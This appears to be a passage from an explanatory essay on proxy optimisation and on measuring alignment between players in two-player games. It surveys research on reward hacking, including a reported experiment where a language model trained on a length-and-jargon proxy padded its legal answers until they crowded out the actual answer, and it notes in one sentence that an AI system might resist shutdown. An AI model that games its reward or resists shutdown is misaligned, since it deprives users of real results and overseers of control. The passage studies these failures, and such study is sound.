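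This theory is more specific than Manheim and Garrabrant's list about when to expect failure, which is when the stakes are high and there are many ways to raise the proxy. It fits the regressional form less well, because Bob still overestimates the winner even though the flats don't respond to Ann's scores and her scores are exactly as accurate after his choice as before it. John and colleagues admit that nobody has rigorously tested the supposed link between complexity and failure, and that they don't know what a formal model of their mechanism would look like.

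The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several disputed whose goal should count. According to John and colleagues, Nonacs argued that a peahen who chooses a mate with a showy tail may not be making a mistake even if the tail doesn't indicate health, because her sons will inherit it and attract mates. Pernu, they report, pointed out that addiction is a success for the dopamine system, and proposed judging failure by the goal of the larger system to which the part belongs.

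John and colleagues reply that failure is always relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no choice is uniquely correct. They add that the larger system doesn't always deserve priority, since a company may profit from its customers' addictions. The reply is sound, but it means that one can describe any system so that nothing in it has failed. The theory therefore can't show that something has gone wrong until somebody specifies a goal. This is less of a problem for Ann's flat, because we have already decided to judge the result by her utility and not by the landlord's satisfaction.

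Sacco argues that economists who assume people maximise utility mistake pleasure for the organism's real goal, survival and health. He also argues that the brain balances many requirements instead of maximising one quantity. This is a fair criticism of utility in Bentham's sense but not in the modern sense, because a modern utility function can represent any consistent way of balancing several aims.

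## When does maximising a proxy leave people worse off?

Suppose a planner wants Ann and Bob's combined payment to be as high as possible but can observe only Ann's dollars. He maximises those by imposing the outcome in which she gets 5 and Bob gets nothing. If they would otherwise have cooperated, he has lowered the total from 6 to 5. If they would both have defected, he has raised it from 2 to 5. We can't tell which he did without knowing what they would have done otherwise. In both cases, Bob gets the least he can in this game.

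### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that the same thing happens to omitted features much more generally. In their model, a person asks a robot to improve the world:

- Each state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature she cares about. Her utility rises with every feature.
- Every feature uses up resources, and the resources are limited.
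- Each feature has a lower bound, the least of it that there can be.
- The proxy rises with every feature it mentions, but it omits at least one.

The robot changes the world to raise the proxy as far as possible. If it settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lower bound. To see why, suppose one omitted feature were still above its bound. The robot could reduce that feature slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

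Their example is a system that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, because users' attention is limited. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Suppose the system starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others, which gives a utility of 16. As it gradually shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, all four features reach 5, and utility peaks at 20. If no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for diversity or well-being. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but utility has also ended at 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

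The theorem alone doesn't show that the person ends up worse off. If one unit of *y* takes the same resources as one unit of *x* but does twice as much good, the best plan is to put everything into *y*, and a proxy that omits *x* leads to that plan. To guarantee harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness*. For any level of utility *u*, the set of states that are within the person's resources and give her at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds, must include its boundary and must not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, a large enough change of any kind either takes more resources than she has or leaves her with less utility than *u*.

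If compactness holds, maximising the proxy will push utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness guarantees that, among the states that give the person at least *u*, one state has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by cutting an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie outside this set of states, where the person's utility is below *u*. Compactness typically holds when each feature does less good per unit of resources as it grows.

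### Worse than what?

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In his main example, a person cares about two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. Her true utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

She does best by splitting the resources equally, which makes each feature about 3.32 and her utility 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only *x* gives *y* = 0 and *x* = log₂ 19, or about 4.25. If she started at (3, 3), her utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if she started at (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25.

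The person who started at (2, 2) gains in this example, even though compactness holds. The theorem guarantees harm only if *y* can fall far enough, and here *y* cannot go below zero. If it could fall to −10, the robot would push it there to raise *x* by another 0.07, and her utility would be −5.68. We can't infer from compactness whether the world allows values that low.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The person who started at (3, 3) still ends up in a state she likes less. But the set of feasible states that give her at least 0 now includes states with arbitrarily low *x* and *y*, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. It would be odd if proxies could do harm only when utility has no lower limit.

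He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then can't produce any of these states, because it drives all omitted features to their lower bounds. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

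We can measure the harm in the same two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible utility minus the utility after maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility at the start minus the utility after maximising the proxy.

| Case | Start | Result | Best possible | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neth's example from (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Neth's example from (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
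| Planner, after mutual cooperation | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner, after mutual defection | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | −3 |

The ideal loss doesn't depend on the start, so it is 6 − 5 = 1 in both of the planner's cases.

Minimal Balance holds in all four cases, but Actual Balance holds only where the actual loss is positive. The ideal loss is how much a better measure would be worth. The person should measure *y* as well if the burden of doing so would be less than 2.40 in utility. The actual loss shows whether she should have used the proxy at all.

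Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion that maximising a proxy leaves people worse off. The theorem shows that omitted features end at their lower bounds, and Actual Balance is the condition that such states are worse than the present one. The condition is still useful because we can check it. For example, a department that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for having no original ones. Neth also concedes that his results concern only the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm occurs.

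### Wrong weights

A proxy can also include everything that matters but give it the wrong weights. Suppose Ann gives Bob a budget of 1 to divide between food, *f*, and heating, *h*. Her utility is 0.5 ln *f* + 0.5 ln *h*, but Bob thinks the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. He maximises his formula when the last penny spent on each item adds the same amount to it, so 0.9/*f* = 0.1/*h* and he spends 90% of the budget on food. Ann's utility is then −1.20, which is 0.51 lower than the −0.69 she would have got from an even split.

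The size of a utility unit is arbitrary, so it helps to convert this loss into money. If Bob had split a budget of only 0.6 evenly, Ann's utility would also have been −1.20. His mistake is therefore as bad for her as losing 40% of the budget.

| Bob's assumed weights | Ann's loss | Equally good budget, split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 20% |
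| 0.999, 0.001 | 2.76 | 6% |
| 1, 0 | unlimited | 0% |

Moderate errors cause little loss, but the loss grows without bound as the assumed weight on heating approaches zero. Neth's example is the same problem in different notation. If 2^*x* and 2^*y* are the dollars spent on each feature, the person has 20 dollars and must spend at least 1 on each. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Bob would spend 18 and 2, for a loss of 1.47. If he omitted *y*, the loss would be 2.40, which is finite only because he can't spend less than a dollar on *y*.

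Even a small weight protects heating here because the first few pennies spent on it do so much good. Without diminishing returns, Bob would spend the whole budget on whichever item had the larger assumed weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about proxies that rise with every feature people care about. If the feasible states are bounded, then for any state where no feature can be increased without reducing another, some proxy of this kind has its maximum there, even if people like that state least of all such states. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them so badly that it gives up satisfaction entirely. The theorem shows that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not that training is likely to produce one.

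Giving something a small weight can also do great harm if it should have none. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at a stage that is useful only as a means, or go on to the final goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the means, the agent gets the highest average reward by never moving on. Similarly, if Bob thought savings were worth a little in themselves, he might keep saving for Ann's holiday and never book it.

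### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the person forbid the robot from changing the omitted features. In Neth's example, a robot that starts at (2, 2) and must leave *y* alone can raise *x* to 4, for a utility of 6. From (3, 3), it can raise *x* to 3.58, for a utility of 6.58. Both utilities are higher than the 4.25 it reaches without the restriction. However, it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large number of things that nobody has listed.

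She can also change the proxy as the world changes. At (4, 2), the robot is spending 16 dollars on *x* and 4 on *y*, so an extra dollar does four times as much good spent on *y*. She should now tell the robot to maximise *y*. Her utility rises from 6 to 6.64 as the spending becomes equal, but unless she interrupts the robot then, it will continue until *x* is zero and her utility is 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the robot to change the world slowly relative to how fast people can react. They also assume that it doesn't waste resources. A robot that might destroy a great deal of *y* for a tiny gain in *x* could do harm even in a very short time, and the only instruction guaranteed to be safe would be to switch off.

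Neth objects that this remedy requires the person to know how much each feature matters in every state. If she could measure all that, she would hardly need a proxy. The objection is weaker when she only has to notice what has become scarce. At (4, 2), she needs to know that more resources should go to *y*, which is easier than writing down her whole utility function.

Neth's own suggestion requires even less knowledge. The person maximises the best proxy she can find, stops when things get worse and looks for a better one. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it limits the damage if she can tell whether things are getting worse. She may not be able to, because some harms appear late and others are unrelated to the proxy. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

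### Proxies that can never mislead

Can a proxy be safe however hard we maximise it? *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true objective *unhackable* if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. A policy is a rule, which may involve chance, for what a system does in each situation.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the robot gets one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If it gets a point only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

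The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot may randomise. Cleaning only the attic scores 1, while a 90% chance of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen, with a 10% chance of cleaning nothing, scores 0.9 on average. The second option scores lower even though it gives the owner 1.8 clean rooms on average instead of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant. The argument is simplest when the system can choose at random between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one. Suppose that neither objective is constant and that they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best for both objectives and another is worst for both. Any other policy is exactly as good for the true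 objective as a gamble that gives the best policy with some probability *α* and the worst otherwise. For the proxy, it is as good as the same kind of gamble with probability *β*. If *α* and *β* differed, a gamble with a probability halfway between them would be better than the policy by one objective and worse by the other. So *α* and *β* must be equal for every policy, which means that the two objectives rank all policies the same way.

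Von Neumann and Morgenstern used these probabilities to measure utility. An unhackable proxy that isn't constant must therefore be a positive affine transformation of the true objective, so it doesn't simplify that objective.

Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist when the system has finitely many policies to choose from. Their definition is also strict: a proxy is hackable if any switch from one policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, however slightly, even if no training process would ever make that switch. Their impossibility result therefore rules out a guarantee that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward, but it doesn't imply that maximising a typical proxy does harm.

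### Why should divergence do harm?

A proxy that differs from the true objective could in principle lead to better results than expected. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this the "reverse Goodhart" problem. For any proxy *U* and true objective *V*, we can define another objective, 2*U* − *V*. Whenever *V* is lower than *U*, 2*U* − *V* is higher than *U* by the same amount. So a difference between two objectives can't by itself explain why maximising one should harm the other.

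The planner's proxy is Ann's dollars, and his true objective is the total. The mirror image is twice Ann's dollars minus the total, which is her lead over Bob. Moving the players from mutual cooperation to Ann exploiting Bob lowers the total from 6 to 5 but raises her lead from 0 to 5. If the planner had wanted to maximise her lead, omitting Bob's money would have done no harm.

The asymmetry comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions that people want more of every feature and that every feature takes resources. Under these assumptions, a robot that diverts resources takes them from things people value. The assumptions don't hold in a hospital that spends hours on paperwork nobody needs, where a proxy that omits paperwork could make everyone better off. Pollution fits the assumptions if the feature is clean air, which people want and which takes resources to maintain. A firm that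 counts only output gives up clean air and pollutes more.

Maximising a proxy is more likely to harm people when the present arrangement already reflects what they want, as Actual Balance requires. Harm is also more likely when good outcomes are rare, because an agent that aims at an outcome for reasons unrelated to how good it is will probably not reach a good one.

### How much must a safe objective contain?

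Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) develop this second idea in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy, which depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained control system knows nothing about its surroundings and will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold *t*, set between the values of these two outcomes.

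To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a certain amount of information about the designer's preferences. Let *ε* be the average value of pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The proxy must then contain at least

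(1/*p*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*ε*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *ε*))]

bits. The expression in brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* is there because a good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs to specify alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that this amount could be prohibitive. A single outcome for an AI system that maintains a firm's software might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. But the bound can also be small. If *t* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.01, the bracketed expression is about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The bound becomes enormous only if good outcomes are extremely rare or particular outcomes are extremely hard to bring about.

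The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help anyone predict the value of another. Real preferences usually follow patterns. Someone who knows that Ann hates being cold can judge many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but they still assume independence between groups and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore gives strong reason to worry about objectives that someone must learn case by case, but less reason to worry about preferences that follow a pattern.

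Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can do good with very little information. Suppose the agent maximises the proxy but is penalised for departing from the harmless behaviour of an agent that knows nothing. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and penalty strength produces a better result than that harmless behaviour, as long as some of the policies that look equally good without any information are actually better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

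### Over-optimisation in training

Experiments with language models have shown the pattern this result would lead us to expect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models to score highly on a proxy, a learned reward model. As the models moved away from their original behaviour, the true reward rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy kept rising. The "true" reward was the score from a larger reward model that stood in for people, so the experiment compared two reward models and did not directly measure divergence from human judgement.

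In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to answer legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. They then measured this proxy against correct answers on 320 yes-or-no questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
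| Correct answers, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped giving answers, and the 65.7% is based on only about 35 of them. It hadn't clearly become worse at law. Each response was limited to 256 tokens (pieces of words), and the model had to put its answer at the end. Because the proxy rewarded length, responses grew until they filled the limit and left no room for the answer. This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with tokens as the limited resource and the answer as the omitted feature. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and they tested only one model in one training run.

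How much harm this did depends on how bad it is to get no answer. If we count a missing answer as a failure, performance fell from 50% to 7%. Sahoo and Shenk also scored correct answers as +1, wrong answers as −1 and missing answers as 0. The average score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because the model also stopped giving most of its wrong answers. Someone who would act on a wrong answer might prefer this second measure.

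Stopping early would have limited the damage only if the researchers had stopped very early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. These figures show no sign of an initial improvement. Early stopping is more useful when optimising the proxy improves the true objective at first, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, and when somebody measures the true objective often enough to notice when it peaks.

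Using several proxies can help if they don't share the same fault. Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect responses that merely looked impressive, but it depended mostly on length. Training pushed it close to its maximum for almost every response, so it no longer distinguished good responses from bad. They also checked whether citations had a plausible format, but this didn't help because every case name they extracted after training passed. Neth makes the general point that a whole set of proxies can still omit something nobody can measure.

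The researchers could measure whether an answer was correct, so they could have added correctness to the reward. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that it would need a large weight. A bare "yes" scores about −1.1 on the original proxy, while the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a short correct answer would need more than 2 extra points to compete. They also suggest asking for the answer first and no longer rewarding length beyond the limit.

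## How can one player's alignment with another be measured?

If Ann and Bob split their winnings equally, whatever helps one helps the other. If each instead receives their own winnings minus the other's, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The original game, in which each keeps their own winnings, lies somewhere between these extremes. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner asked what we would need to know, besides the payoffs, to express the players' alignment in any two-player game as a number.

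Turner suggested what such a measure should do:

- It should be lowest for constant-sum games and highest for common-payoff games.
- Bob's alignment with Ann may differ from hers with him. If he always cooperates and she always defects, he serves her interests but she doesn't serve his.
- Changing the zero or the unit of either player's payoffs should make no difference, because a positive affine transformation leaves preferences unchanged.
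- It probably has to take account of what the players do, since different parts of a table can give them different incentives.

No measure can meet the first requirement for a game that is both constant-sum and common-payoff, such as one in which every outcome gives both players 2. A sensible measure will be undefined for such a game.

### Correlating the payoffs

An obvious candidate is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the outcomes. In the original game, each player's payoffs average 2.25. In the four outcomes, in order, Ann's payoffs differ from this average by 0.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −1.25, and Bob's by 0.75, 2.75, −2.25 and −1.25. Multiplying Ann's difference by Bob's for each outcome and adding the results gives −10.25. Each player's squared differences add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or −0.69.

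The correlation between two players' payoffs doesn't depend on either player's units. It is 1 in every common-payoff game and −1 in every constant-sum game, except games whose payoffs never vary. The physics paper *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* varies this correlation to move randomly generated games continuously from zero-sum to identical payoffs.

Turner's objection was that correlation gives every outcome the same weight, including outcomes that nobody would choose. In the equal-split game, for example, the correlation is 1. Suppose we give Ann the option to hand Bob 10 dollars instead of playing. She would never do this, but the option adds two outcomes to the table, one for each of Bob's moves, in which her payoff is −10 and his is 10. The correlation then falls to −0.96.

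We could exclude such options by deleting dominated strategies before we calculate the correlation. This would remove Ann's 10-dollar gift. In the original game, however, defecting dominates cooperating for both players, so only mutual defection would remain, and correlation is undefined for a single outcome. We would also have deleted mutual cooperation, the only outcome that shows what Ann and Bob could win together. Correlation gives us no way to separate the unreached outcomes that are irrelevant to the players' alignment from those that are central to it.

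### A common part and a competitive part

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split a game into two simpler ones. If Ann's payoff is *a* and Bob's is *b*, then

(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2).

The first term is a common-payoff game, the second is a zero-sum game, and this split is unique. Each player's payoff in the original game is half of the two players' total plus half of that player's lead over the other.

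The split also explains the correlation of −0.69. The squared deviations from the average payoff add up to 2.25 in the common part and 12.5 in the competitive part. The common part therefore accounts for 15% of the variation in each player's payoffs and the competitive part for 85%. The correlation is the common share minus the competitive share, before rounding. This holds whenever the two players' payoffs have the same variance, because ((*a* + *b*)/2)² − ((*a* − *b*)/2)² = *ab*.

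The sizes of the two parts don't show whether both parts reward the same action. Swapping the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection gives a game called Deadlock, in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. It contains the same four pairs of numbers, so the correlation is still −0.69, and defecting still dominates. But selfish players now reach the highest total payoff instead of the lowest.

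In *Classification by decomposition*, Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021) use this interaction to classify all symmetric two-player, two-strategy games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the common part favours cooperating and the competitive part favours defecting, whereas in Deadlock both parts favour defecting. Böörs and colleagues point out that a classification based only on equilibria would put the two games together. They also simulated repeated versions of the games and describe the results as preliminary support for their classes.

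We can know all of the players' incentives and still not know how aligned they are. Suppose mutual defection in the original game paid each player 2 instead of 1. A player would then gain exactly 2 by defecting, whatever the other did. Two different games create this same incentive. In one, both players receive 2 dollars for every player who defects, so their interests are identical. In the other, anyone who defects takes 2 dollars from the other player, so their interests are opposed. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) identifies a class of games that are strategically equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-payoff game. To measure alignment, we need to know how each player's choice affects the other player as well as the chooser.

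Kalai and Kalai instead made the split to find a fair agreement when players can sign contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor makes 3 dollars per customer and the second makes 1. Each does better at the beach wherever the other goes, so without an agreement they both go there and earn 300 and 100. If the first went to the beach and the second to the airport, they would earn 680 together. The proposed agreement gives each of them half of this, 340, and then moves 100 from the second to the first, because the first would win that amount in the competitive part. They end up with 440 and 240, which requires the first to pay the second 160.

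This solution assumes that the payoffs are money, that players can transfer it and that they care only about how much they get on average. A game in the longer paper, Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), shows why these assumptions matter. One player can do nothing, which leaves both with 0, or give up 1 dollar so that the other gains 3. If they can make a deal, the first player gives up the dollar, the second pays her 2 dollars and each ends up with 1. Suppose instead that the numbers are utilities and that side payments are impossible. We may then divide the second player's utilities by 3, and the outcomes become (0, 0) and (−1, 1). This is a constant-sum game, so the players have nothing to agree on.

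### The best total and the best each could hope for

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, compared three totals: the total the players reach, the best total in the table, and the sum of each player's own best payoff. Each is no larger than the next. If Ann and Bob both defect, the totals are 2, 6 and 10. The difference between 2 and 6 is what they lose by failing to coordinate. The difference between 6 and 10 exists because they can't both have their favourite outcome, and Stavrianos and Turner used it to measure misalignment. Written as a negative number, this *best-total gap* is 6 − 10 = −4.

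The gap is 0 in every common-payoff game, but also in any other game where one outcome is best for both players. The deer hunt therefore counts as perfectly aligned, even though a hunter who deserts his partner leaves her without the deer. Stavrianos and Turner acknowledged that not every game with a gap of 0 is a common-payoff game.

A more serious objection is that the gap depends on the units. Recording the payments in cents changes it from −4 to −400. We could fix this by rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, which makes the gap 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. The gap can then be no lower than −1, because a player who gets their favourite outcome already contributes 1 to the total. Every constant-sum game has a gap of exactly −1. But the gap now depends on each player's worst outcome. Adding an outcome that costs each player 95 dollars would change it from −0.8 to −0.04. That change may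 be right if the outcome could happen, since Ann and Bob would share a strong interest in avoiding it, but it is misleading if neither would ever let it happen.

In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure that avoids the problem of units. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) describes it as the share of the players' possible pairs of demands that can't be satisfied together. Ann and Bob can each secure 1 by defecting, and each can get at most 5. If we plot her payoff against his, their possible demands fill a square from (1, 1) to (5, 5), with an area of 16. Mutual cooperation can satisfy any pair of demands up to 3 each, which covers an area of 4. The demands in the remaining area of 12 can't be satisfied together, so the index is 12/16 = 0.75. It would be 0 in the equal-split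 game and 1 in the game where each player receives their lead.

Unlike correlation, Axelrod's index distinguishes the Prisoner's Dilemma from Deadlock, though perhaps not as we would expect. In Deadlock, each player can secure 3, and any outcome that gives one player more than 3 gives the other less than 3. The index is therefore 1. Selfish players do well in Deadlock, but only because each can secure 3 whatever the other does, and their interests conflict over anything above that.

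Hausken's main objection concerns games with two equilibria where each player prefers a different one. Suppose the equilibria pay (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the players get (1, 2) if neither gives in. Axelrod's index is then 1/6. If they would get (0, 0) instead, the index falls to 1/16, although both have more to lose from a breakdown. Hausken argues that conflict should increase, because a player who fears a breakdown is more likely to give in, which gives the other more reason to insist. The product of the payoff differences that he thinks should determine conflict rises from 2 to 9. But this product measures how hard the players will fight, whereas Axelrod's index measures how incompatible their aims are, which is closer to what Turner asked for. Hausken's criticism does undermine Axelrod's further claim that a higher index makes conflictful behaviour more likely.

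### Bob's alignment with Ann

Correlation, the best-total gap and Axelrod's index each give one number for a pair of payoff columns, so they don't distinguish Bob's alignment with Ann from Ann's alignment with Bob. Three of the replies to Turner can give a separate number for each player's alignment with the other.

One measure counts how often the players prefer the same outcome. For each of Bob's moves, we mark the outcome Ann would choose, and for each of Ann's moves, the outcome Bob would choose. In the original game, Ann's marked outcomes are "only Ann defects" and "both defect", and Bob's are "only Bob defects" and "both defect". Bob shares one of Ann's two preferred outcomes, so his alignment with her is 50%. But an outcome marked for both players is just a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The equal-split game and the game in which each player receives their lead each have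 one such equilibrium, so both also score 50%. The measure therefore fails Turner's first requirement.

Another reply ranks Bob's actions twice, by how good they are for Ann and by how good they are for Bob, assuming that Ann moves second and does what is best for herself. Bob's alignment with Ann is the similarity of the two rankings, scored from −1 to 1. In the original game, Ann defects whatever Bob does. She gets 5 and he gets 0 if he cooperates, and both get 1 if he defects. The rankings are opposite, so the score is −1.

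This measure can give the two players very different scores. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose 0 or 1, Ann's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and Bob's is his number minus hers. If Bob chooses 1 instead of 0, both payoffs rise, so his alignment with her is 1. If Ann chooses 1 instead of 0, her payoff rises and his falls, so her alignment with him is −1. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, which doesn't show either effect. The ranking measure is coarse, however, because a player with only two actions can only score −1 or 1 unless there is a tie.

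The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the answer that Turner accepted. Take Ann's strategy as given, and find the lowest and highest expected payoffs that Bob could have given her. His alignment with her is

(what she gets − the lowest) / (the highest − the lowest).

If Ann cooperates, Bob can give her 0 or 3. He scores 0 if he defects, 1 if he cooperates, and *q* if he cooperates with probability *q*. A third action that gave her 2 would score 2/3. Changing the zero or the unit of Ann's payoffs doesn't affect the score, because any added constant cancels in the subtractions and any multiplier cancels in the division. The formula doesn't use Bob's own payoffs.

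Bob's own payoffs affect his alignment score only if we assume something about how he chooses. If he always plays a best response, he scores 1 in a common-payoff game and 0 in a constant-sum game, since whatever is best for him there is worst for Ann. Without that assumption, he could score 1 even in a constant-sum game by deliberately letting her win.

The coefficient is undefined when Bob can't affect Ann's payoff. In the deer hunt, Ann gets 1 if she hunts hare, whatever Bob does. In matching pennies, if she shows heads half the time, she wins half the time whatever he shows, so the formula gives 0/0 at the game's only equilibrium. Kosoy suggested letting Bob choose after seeing Ann's strategy. If he sees her coin, he can make her win or lose for certain, and a selfish Bob then scores 0. It seems better to leave the undefined cases undefined, since a Bob who can't affect Ann can neither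 serve her interests nor act against them. Turner proposed setting them to 1 because Bob can't act against her interests.

### Replacing Bob's money with his utility

So far both players' payoffs have been dollars. Suppose Ann's dollars represent her interests, but Bob gives her money a weight of 0.8. His utilities for the four outcomes are then 5.4, 5, 4 and 1.8, as before. The table compares the measures in both cases and in the two extreme games, assuming Bob does what is best by his own numbers.

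| Measure | Lead over the other | Equal split | Ann's money, Bob's money | Ann's money, Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −1 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.14 |
| Best-total gap | −10 | 0 | −4 | −1.4 |
| Gap, payoffs rescaled to 0–1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.39 |
| Shared preferred outcomes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Similarity of action rankings | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Kosoy's coefficient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
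| Axelrod's index (high means conflict) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The rules and payments are the same in the last two columns, and only our description of Bob differs. Yet the correlation changes sign, and Kosoy's coefficient goes from its minimum to its maximum because Bob now cooperates whether or not Ann does.

The last column also suggests a reply to the complaint that correlation is symmetric. To measure Bob's alignment with Ann, we should correlate what he wants with what is good for her, which gives 0.14. To measure Ann's alignment with Bob, we should correlate what she wants with what is good for him, which gives −0.69 if both are money. The two correlations have to be equal only if we use the same number for what a player wants and for what is good for that player.

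The measures give this Bob different scores for alignment. Kosoy's coefficient is 1 because he does everything he can for Ann in this game. The correlation is only 0.14 because he still cares about his own money, and would put it first if helping her cost him enough. The correlation would still be only 0.39 if he valued her dollars as much as his own, and it reaches 1 only if he cares about nothing but her money. A correlation of 1 is therefore an odd target for someone who wants a helpful partner, because a helpful partner can have other interests as long as they don't get in the way of helping.

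Another problem with using Bob's utility to calculate the best-total gap is that it adds his utility to Ann's dollars. The gap of −1.4 assumes that one unit of his utility is worth one of her dollars. Kalai and Kalai's agreements have a similar problem, because their method requires a payment to add as much to one side as it takes from the other. If Ann pays this Bob a dollar, she loses 1 but his utility rises by only 0.2, because he minds her loss.

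### Is a good act enough?

One critic thought Kosoy had answered a different question from Turner's. Turner had asked about incentives, while Kosoy's coefficient scores a single act. The critic argued that outcomes can be good or bad for someone, but only agents and incentives can be aligned. When we call an AI system aligned with us, we mean it would tend to serve our interests in a wide range of situations, not that it did so once.

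We could apply the coefficient to everything a system ever does by treating its whole program as one strategy in one very large game. A high coefficient would then mean little more than that the system does us a lot of good. We already knew we wanted that, so the formula would only add a scale.

A better answer is to calculate the coefficient for each of Ann's strategies, assuming that Bob makes the response he most prefers. The result describes his incentives and depends on how much weight he gives to Ann's money.

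| Bob's weight on Ann's money | Coefficient if Ann cooperates | Coefficient if Ann defects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

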